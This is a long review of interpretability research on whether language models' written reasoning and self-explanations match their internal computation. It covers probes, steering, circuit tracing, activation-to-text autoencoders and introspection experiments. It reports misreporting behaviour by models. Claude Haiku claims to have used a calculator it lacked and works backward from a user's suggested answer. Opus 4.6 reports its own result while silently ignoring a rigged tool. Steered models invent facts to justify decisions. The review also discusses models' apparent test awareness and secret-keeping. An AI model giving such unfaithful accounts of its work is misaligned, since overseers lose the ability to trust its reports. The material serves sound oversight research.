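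Another of Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes identified which option the hint had named. For Qwen, with an expert's hint on MMLU questions, the probe was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and 95% accurate at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But Qwen's and Gemma's activations revealed the hint at the end even when the model had not followed it, so finding the hint there doesn't prove that it determined the answer.

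### Decisions to use a tool

AI agents often have to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply directly. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for this decision in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which include both requests that an available tool can meet and requests that none can.

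A simple probe of the model's activations just before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. But the probe may partly have detected whether any tool fitted the request, which the model has to determine before it decides whether to call one. In BFCL, requests with a fitting tool and requests without one also came from separate collections, so the probe could have learned to tell the collections apart.

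The predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end. The dip might mean that the model was seriously considering the other action. Or the newest token's activations might have mostly encoded the next few words, while the information about the decision remained in earlier tokens. These probes used one token at a time, and single-token probes had also failed on R1 when pooled ones succeeded. The predictions from before and after the reasoning agreed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, either the early probe was wrong about the model's tendency or the model changed course.

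Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models towards or away from a tool call, using 100 new examples for each test. These are the results at the strongest setting:

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls that steering prevented | Tool calls that steering induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

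A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the decisions, so the effect did not come from merely disturbing the network. But the researchers steered while the model read the prompt and throughout its response, so the steering could have changed the choice at any stage. When they switched off Qwen's reasoning on When2Call, the same steering prevented only 18% of tool calls and induced only 29%. This suggests that the steering acted partly through the written reasoning, although responses with reasoning are also longer, which gives the steering more tokens to act on.

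In one test, the user said "play baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control. Qwen normally replied that it couldn't play the song. When the researchers steered it towards a tool call, it reasoned that the volume control must be what the user wanted and set the volume to 100.

Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as judges and compared the reasoning with and without steering. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen made up facts, default values or user intentions in its reasoning to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Of the calls that steering had prevented, the judges agreed on 27, and 18 of those mainly showed longer hedging. For example, when asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model questioned whether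 it needed the name of the state, then asked for more information instead of searching.

So a model can write a justification for a choice that an experimenter caused by steering it, but this doesn't show that it does the same without steering. Qwen's unsteered reasoning about the song was sound, since it had no tool for playing music and so didn't call one.

The steering results also come only from small models. Esakkiraja and colleagues found similar early signals in GPT-OSS 20B but didn't steer it, because its architecture required a different technique. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to steer that model's answers on other tasks, with negligible effect. Boppana and colleagues found that larger versions of R1 generally had more readable answers at the start of the reasoning, so early signals may be more common in large models,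 but they may not have the same causal role there.

### Answers worked out on the page

Whether models encode answers before they write any reasoning depends on the task, although *Committed Before Reasoning* treats it as established that they do. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the model how to set out the steps, so it would write that B is 5, then that A is 1 + 5, then that A is 6.

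The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every token and layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best probe before the written steps got the value of A right 17.9% of the time, while the best one during the steps got it right 97.4% of the time. For B, which takes only one addition, accuracy was 50.5% before the steps and 100% during them. Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, no probe got A right more than 26% of the time before the steps, while the best probe during the steps was right more than 93% of the time in every model.

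A failed probe can't prove that the answer was absent, so Kudo and colleagues also replaced some of the activations from one problem with those from another that had a different answer. The final answer often changed to match the other problem when they did this over the written steps, but rarely changed when they did it over the original question. The latest steps containing the value the model needed mattered most.

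These results show that the written steps help produce the answer, but the setting favours this result because the answer takes several operations and the examples prescribe every step. Kudo and colleagues studied only how the reasoning produces the answer, not how the question shapes the reasoning.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied less rigid reasoning on mathematics, logic and science questions. They made the models answer after every sentence and kept only responses in which the reasoning had clearly helped. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which came after 13% to 23% of the text for Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS 20B. Before that sentence, the models sometimes made other confident guesses that they later dropped.

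Scalena and colleagues call the text after the jump epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no influence on the answer. Their own test suggests a weaker conclusion. They altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics and checked whether the answer survived:

| Share of numbers altered | Answers that survived changes before the jump | Answers that survived changes after it |
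|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later text mattered less, but altering half of its numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when the researchers altered the earlier text, they removed everything after the jump, so the model had no later text in which to recover.

### The final answer or the next word

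Reasoning often names several candidates before it settles on one. Just before a name appears, the activations must contain what the model needs to write it, so a probe for the final answer may only be detecting the next candidate to be mentioned. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) distinguished these possibilities in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training one probe for the next candidate and another for the final answer on activations from the same positions.

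On artificial logic puzzles, just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, a probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. A probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6%. A probe could barely detect the final answer sixteen tokens before the model stated it, but was 85.7% accurate one token before.

Han and colleagues found the opposite when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a pooled probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The probe predicted the final answer much better than the next option the model would mention. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than the correct one. The two experiments differed in task, model, probe and positions,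 and Han and colleagues can't say which difference mattered. They conclude that even when a probe predicts the answer well, this does not establish when the model commits to it.

### From an early answer to a rationalisation

An early signal can match the final answer because both tend to be right. Suppose a model's first impression of heart patients is correct in 85 of 100 cases, and its written reasoning, which uses only the patient's record and not the first impression, reaches the correct answer in all 100. A probe that detects the first impression will predict the final answer 85% of the time, even though the first impression decided none of the cases.

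A probe also can't show that the written reasoning is a rationalisation, meaning that it omits or misstates what determined the answer. R1 may have known what "New World Order" meant from the start, in which case it was misleading to write as if it were recalling the term. But the historical facts in its text could still be what determined its answer.

Whether the model had already settled on the answer is easier to test, because a settled answer should survive a change in the reasoning. Cox and colleagues tried this with five Gemma and Qwen models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They probed for the final answer just before the reasoning began. They also took responses in which the model had been right, and replaced the reasoning either with an ellipsis or with a slightly altered version that pointed to the wrong answer. These are averages over the five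 models:

| Task | Probe AUC before the reasoning | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) | Answers changed with no reasoning | Answers changed with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 | 7% | 68% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 | 1% | 18% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.91 | 9.4 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.75 | 9.7 | 6% | 32% |

On the anachronism questions, such as whether a soldier at Iwo Jima could have spoken into an iPhone, the probe predicted the final answers almost perfectly, and the models hardly needed the reasoning. Yet wrong reasoning overturned most of their correct answers, and 78% of them for two of the models. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed before the reasoning but "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override them. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reaches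 a similar conclusion about models that do their intermediate reasoning in activations instead of words.

The steering results were also mixed. Steering along the probe's direction always flipped more answers than steering along random directions, but random directions also flipped a fair number, especially in the smaller models. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 mini classify the reasoning behind 200 wrong answers that steering had produced. In 47 cases, false premises supported the answer, such as a claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In another 40, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. The largest group, with 108 cases, had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like damaged reasoning than skilful rationalisation.

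A clinician usually can't see a commercial model's activations but can run a rough version of the replacement test. The clinician can edit a "high risk" assessment so that its argument leads to "low risk", delete the verdict, and ask the model to complete it in several fresh contexts. If the model still concludes "high risk" every time, the written argument probably has little influence on the verdict. If the verdict changes, the answer wasn't fixed in advance, although the model may just have followed the edited text.

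## The model's stated method compared with traced computation

A model can misdescribe how it got an answer even when the answer is right. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a model's stated method with its traced computation. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

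That is the method people learn at school, and it works. But when the researchers traced the computation behind the answer, they found a different one. It involved features, which are patterns in the activations that people can label with a concept, on two main paths:

- One path estimated the size of the total. It added something near 36 to something near 60 and reached a total near 92.
- The other path found only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

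The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95.

The same team tested this account by suppressing features in Haiku (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). With the features for "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the original size. That answer fits both accounts, because carrying would also give 98 for 39 + 59. The better evidence is that suppressing the last-digit features left the size path mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did not affect the last-digit path, whereas in the school method the tens depend on what the ones carry over. The match was not perfect, since suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same logic predicts 92.

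Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process. If so, its reply is like those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who gave the reasons people usually give. The carrying method would still usually predict Haiku's answers to other sums, so the reply is wrong only about what caused the answer.

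In this example, Haiku also answered without showing any working. If it had written out the carry first, that step might have helped produce the answer, as written steps did in Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

### Reasoning followed, invented and worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the computation behind written reasoning, with mixed results. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the trace showed the network finding the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation.

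Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a number. The trace showed no sign of a calculation, although the tracing method could have missed one.

They then gave Haiku the cosine problem again, but with a user who had worked it out by hand and got 4. The problem multiplies the cosine by 5, so the user could be right only if the cosine was 4 / 5 = 0.8. Haiku wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine and then got 4 from it, but according to the trace, the network got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's answer away from 0.8.

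The researchers also varied the user's suggested answer. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning ended at the new suggestion each time. On the square root, it always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This test needs no access to the network's internals, and it would have revealed the suggestion's influence without the trace. The trace added direct evidence of the backward step, but it couldn't show why the network used the user's answer.

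### From a graph to a tested claim

The method behind these results, circuit tracing, has three stages:

1. **Build a readable substitute.** A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons that process the information at each token. The researchers train a replacement for the neurons, made of features that mostly stay inactive on any one input. Haiku's replacement had 30 million features.
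2. **Draw an attribution graph.** They run a prompt through the substitute and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They remove the minor contributions, then label and group the remaining features by hand.
3. **Intervene in the original model.** They suppress or activate the features in Haiku itself and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

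The third stage matters most, as another of the paper's examples shows. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contains "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin", which favours two steps. But the graph describes the substitute, which could reach the same answer by a different route from Haiku's. The interventions test Haiku:

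| Change made inside Haiku | What the model then answered |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| "Dallas" features suppressed | Other state capitals |
| "Say a capital" features suppressed | Something other than a capital |
| "Texas" features replaced with "California" features | Sacramento |

Replacing the "Texas" features changed the answer from "Austin", so the features did not merely accompany it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this experiment as the best available standard for an explanation, because the test was separate from the explanation and could have refuted it. They add that the features still belong to the substitute model, so the test reduces but does not remove the dependence on it.

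A successful intervention on a feature also doesn't show that every route to the answer passes through it. The Dallas graph includes a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas". If Haiku explained its answer as a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin, it would describe one route correctly but omit the shortcut.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives a more extreme example from GPT-2 small, a much older model. The model completed sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Some features responded strongly to a particular name, and removing them weakened the model's preference for that name. But the model still chose the right name in 98% of cases with fifteen such features removed at once.

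### What a trace leaves out

The substitute is an imperfect copy of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that, on prompts that excluded the easiest cases, the substitute for a small 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original 50% of the time. For Haiku, the substitute's reconstruction error was 21.7%. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add the missing amounts back in so that the output matches exactly. But nobody can interpret those corrections, and the substitute may still reach the same output by a different method than the original.

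The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced Haiku's answer, "B", to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. A graph of the 60-year-old man's assessment might also fail to show how the model chose its answer if the clinician had listed "high risk" and "low risk" as options.

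Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They write that even in those examples, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. So the addition example shows that a model's stated method can be wrong, but the published examples can't show how often that happens.

Each graph also takes a lot of expert work. After pruning, it often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and the labels depend on human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some arithmetic features when they relied on text examples alone. They labelled one "the sum ends in 5" when it responded to a 6 and a 9 being added. They could check arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but they expect such errors to be worse for vaguer concepts.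 The interventions are also coarse, since they usually change a whole group of features at once, at whichever layers have the largest effect.

In the first of two medical examples from Lindsey and colleagues, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen. Haiku recommended asking about visual disturbances and wrote that her case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The trace matched this explanation, with the pregnancy features contributing most to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

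The second patient was a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku recommended asking about chest pain, and one reason it gave was that such pain could indicate an immediately life-threatening heart condition. In the graph, the features for that condition received only weak input from his symptoms. The stated reason was sensible, but the trace neither confirmed nor refuted it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the danger had influenced the choice of question, or whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses at all.

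### Translating activations into sentences

A newer method avoids the graphs by putting activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations from a single token at a single layer and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards a description if the reconstruction is close to the original activations.

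The score is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture:

score = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h* is the original set of activations, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, *h̄* is the average over many texts, and E means taking the average. If guessing *h̄* every time gives an average error of 10 and the reconstructions give an average error of 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

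The verbaliser's way of describing activations comes partly from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The two copies first trained on these summaries, for which Opus was instructed to work out what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text. The descriptions therefore began as one model's plausible guesses about another, and a penalty in later training kept them close to that style.

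The descriptions have still led to findings that other methods confirmed. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool. They had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 when it first read the problem and later used that answer instead of the tool's.

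Attribution graphs supported this interpretation. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem. Its final answer drew on both its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. That conclusion is less certain, because the graphs confirm where 491 came from but not what the model intended.

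In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the message gave any plausible clue, such as the word "vodka". This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

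The main criticism, from Šekrst and Geld, is that a description can score well without being right about what an activation does, because it only has to distinguish that activation from others. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, removing the second half or replacing it with a false claim about estimating the reader's social class would barely change the score. An intervention could tell these versions apart because they predict different effects on the model's behaviour.

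Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related weakness on one publicly released autoencoder. The experiment used the reconstructor to measure which of two descriptions led to activations closer to the real ones. The right description did better than a description of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim edited in, the original did better only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the difference could be chance.

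This test is small, and it treats the verbaliser's original text as true, although such text often contains errors. But the false claims were about the content of the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it. Claims about the model's processing should be at least as hard to verify.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already reported that their descriptions often contain invented details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text, and that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred across several tokens. Deleting a single true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a single false one, but the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that all of these claims were about the text, not about what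 the model was doing with it.

The developers therefore don't rely on the score alone. In one test, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is the same kind of evidence as the Dallas experiment provides, but weaker.

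Public descriptions of the method have been less careful than the paper. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". In it, Anthropic also warns that the explanations can be wrong, and says it reads them for themes and looks for independent confirmation before fully trusting them.

The tool's descriptions are hardest to confirm where they would be most useful. For 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by making prompts more realistic, and by steering the model towards or away from an internal representation of being tested. The measure generally moved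 in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that it tracks something, but argue that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. That objection seems right, and the results are better evidence of a difference between tests and ordinary use than of a belief about being tested.

### Putting questions to activations

A description may leave out what a researcher wants to know. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples. These included answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive, answering questions about a model's instructions, and predicting the words before or after a passage. In each case, the oracle received activations in place of the text.

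They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. On a task about hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. But on one of the three tasks, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle. The best text-only method was to have the model complete a message beginning with words like "The secret is".

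An oracle's answer can depend on the question as well as the activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. In one case, they asked about a response that involved bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They prefer unprompted descriptions because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can lead the oracle to guess plausibly.

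They also compare their method with asking the model afterwards, for example, whether the conversation was a test. When the model answers, it can reread the whole conversation and notice clues it missed the first time. It might also answer dishonestly. The verbaliser sees only one token's activations, so it has less material for new inferences, and its training rewards a full description even if the original model would have withheld something.

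These advantages don't make the text true. The verbaliser is itself a language model that writes fluent, plausible English, and nothing in its training rewards it for being right about causes. Its text could mention the 60-year-old man's age from general knowledge of heart disease, as a self-explanation could, or because age is present in the activations, even if age had no effect on the answer. In the prediction test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, tools of this kind seldom identified a feature of the prompt as the cause of a behaviour, even when it was.

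So the translation needs the same test as the self-explanation. If the claim in either is that the answer depended on the man's age, the clinician can change his age in a fresh context and see whether the answer changes. If the claim is about an internal step, a researcher can alter that step and make the same comparison.

### When it is worth looking inside

Changing the input and rerunning the model is often enough to test its stated method. To check whether Opus 4.6 had ignored the tool, the researchers could have rigged it to return several different wrong answers. If the model had still reported 491 every time, they could have concluded that its answer didn't depend on the tool's output. Repeated runs like these take little compute and work on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see. By contrast, training an autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 took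 a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors, and the verbaliser then generates about 500 tokens for every token it describes.

But varying the tool's output can't show *when* the model arrived at 491. It might have worked out the answer while reading the problem, or only after seeing a result that looked wrong. The "ends in 91" features were already active before the tool call, which is evidence that it worked out the answer while reading. Internal evidence is also necessary when two methods give the same answers. Haiku could have reached 95 by carrying a 1 or by combining a rough size and a last digit, and the answer fits both methods equally well.

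The same applies to the imaginary ten-year risk formula, since comparing the blood pressure with 120 can give the same answers. The false account could still cause a wrong prediction for an unusual patient. For a young woman with high blood pressure and no other risk factors, the formula might give a low risk while the comparison gives a high one. The clinician can test such a record directly, but has to think of it first.

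A trace can suggest which cases to try. If the model added by carrying, its stated method, there would be no reason to expect trouble with any particular two-digit sum. The trace instead shows it combining a rough estimate with a last digit. An estimate near 90 and a last digit of 5 fit 85 and 95 equally well, so there is reason to expect trouble with such sums.

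## Whether models can report their own internal states

How far a clinician can trust the model's explanation "his blood pressure decided it" before testing it depends partly on whether the model has access to its own processing. Without that access, the model could still give the true cause, but only by inferring it from the conversation, as any reader could, or by repeating something it had learned about itself in training, as the models with planted preferences may have done. Neither method would reveal an unusual influence on this one patient's assessment.

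To test for access, researchers need to know what state a model is in, so they usually create that state themselves.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models. With "dust" as the concept, the main experiment went like this:

1. Record the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for many other words. The difference is a vector for "dust".
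2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, and that some trials are controls.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about, while adding the vector to its activations at one layer.
4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injection, names the concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

The order in step 4 matters because a model that had already written "dust" could notice the word in its own text.

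Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It often missed weak injections, and strong ones made its replies incoherent. When "vegetables" was injected, for example, it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". It could also deny an injection while showing its effect. When "ocean" was injected, it said it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

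An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers with no, and yes answers did not become more common.

The explanation in the prompt mattered, as it had in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test of a Qwen model. When Lindsey left it out and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. This version of the test is closer to the clinician's situation, since nobody tells the clinician's model what to look for.

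Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, and would change if the state did. A model that describes itself as a transformer only because it learned to do so in training is accurate but not grounded.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through text the model has already written. A model that notices it keeps mentioning the ocean has only read its own output.
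- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as a state before describing it. If an injection merely makes "love" the likeliest word after "I am thinking about", the model has registered nothing.

Successful trials meet the first three criteria, but the evidence for metacognitive representation is indirect. The vector for "dust" makes the model more likely to write "dust", but the model has been asked a yes-or-no question. It seems to need an extra step to get from the concept to "yes", and Lindsey did not try to find that step in the network.

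Lindsey concludes that the models have some functional awareness of their internal states, but that this awareness is "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Even in successful trials, the experiment could confirm only that the model had detected the injected concept and named it correctly. It could not confirm other details, such as Opus 4.1's description of one injected thought as "overly intense". The tests predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may have quite different success rates.

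### Reports that need no access

The strongest reply comes from Singh and colleagues, who set two conditions for introspection in a strict sense. The report must require privileged access, and it must involve second-order computation, meaning it comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal processing has changed".

Singh and colleagues applied the privileged-access condition to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who had labelled sentences 0 or 1 according to a model's activations, shown the model some of the labelled sentences, and asked it to predict the labels of others. The model did well, but it may not have needed access to its activations, because the sentences described good or bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her, and some of the labels largely followed that distinction. When Singh and colleagues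 made labels from a direction in the activations with no such meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

They also examined a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which used prompts that contradicted a fact the model knew. An internal measure of how strongly the model represented each claim, the true one and the false one, gave labels with three levels, and the model had to predict them. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them:

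| Model and claim | Model's own predictions correct | Classifier's predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true claim | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true claim | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false claim | 42% | 50% |

Any classifier that succeeds without access to the models' internal states shows that the task doesn't require such access. This holds even if the classifier learned from more examples than the models did, as in this case (450 versus 30). The result doesn't rule out that the models had some access.

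*In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a stricter test of a related ability, controlling an internal state. Models tried to raise a score that secretly depended on their activations while repeating one fixed sentence for 50 turns, so they couldn't succeed by changing the text. The four open-weight models showed no reliable control. Some effects were statistically significant but small and inconsistent.

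### Tampering or just something unusual?

Concept injection meets the privileged-access condition by design, since the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object to what Lindsey infers from it, because "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's experiment. A model could therefore answer correctly by noticing only that something was unusual.

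To separate the two, they added trials with no injection but a very strange prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every reply. When the only choices were an injected thought or none, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real one and 48.5% of trials with the strange prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B also detected real injections with few false alarms, but they too mistook the strange prompt for an injection.

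Singh and colleagues then let the models choose "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the experimenters did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used the strange prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

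Llama reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after the strange prompt, so its answers carried some information about the difference. But after a real injection it chose the two kinds of interference almost equally often, which suggests it detected that something was wrong but not what. With another wording, it performed near chance.

The failure on strange prompts is odd, because the models could read the instruction to be obsessed. They may have misunderstood the question. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested. They don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they accept that a genuine monitor could detect a state without identifying its source.

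### Why correct reports are not enough

If an injection makes a model's activations larger, and the model outputs "my activations were altered" whenever their size passes a threshold, its reports could be accurate, grounded and internal. But the mechanism would work like a thermostat, which responds to temperature without representing anything about its own operation.

Singh and colleagues use this example to explain why accuracy can't establish second-order monitoring. A threshold and a genuine monitor could produce identical reports, so we couldn't tell them apart by counting correct reports. Showing that the report depends on activations isn't enough either, because everything a transformer does depends on them. Classifying a film review, for example, uses a model's internal representation of sentiment but isn't considered introspection.

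They suggest looking for an internal state that responds to several kinds of disturbance and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. Experimenters should also check that the state isn't just responding to a simpler cue, for instance by making activations unusually large without an injection. These tests require evidence from inside the network.

### The parts that produce the report

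*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes one way an injected concept can lead a model to report an injection. The concept activates features called evidence carriers, which suppress "gate" features in later layers. The gates promote the default answer that there was no injection, so suppressing them allows the model to report one. This account relies on features from a separately trained approximation of the model, much like the substitutes in circuit tracing.

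Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided that approximation by studying attention heads, the individual units of a model's attention layers. They gave models a list of ten words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions:

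| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Llama's false-alarm rate depended heavily on the labels. When the digits were in random order, it reported an injection in 87% of trials that had none.

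Zou and colleagues then copied the outputs of selected heads between runs with and without an injection. Sets of 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of each model's total, affected whether the model reported a position. The model often answered "none" despite an injection when these "gate heads" received outputs from a run without one, and it reported injections that had not happened when they received outputs from an injected run.

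One or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position the model named. In one test, the gate heads received outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads received outputs from an injection at another. The models named the injection position used for the router heads in 38% to 40% of trials and the one used for the gate heads in 3% to 5%.

This design answers some of the objections. A general tendency to answer yes can't explain how the model picks the right one of ten positions. It also seems unlikely that the model simply reports any large enough vector, because random vectors as large as the concept vectors led it to the right position in at most 6.7% of trials and produced no more reports than trials without an injection. When the concept's word was written into the list and nothing was injected, the model rarely named that position.

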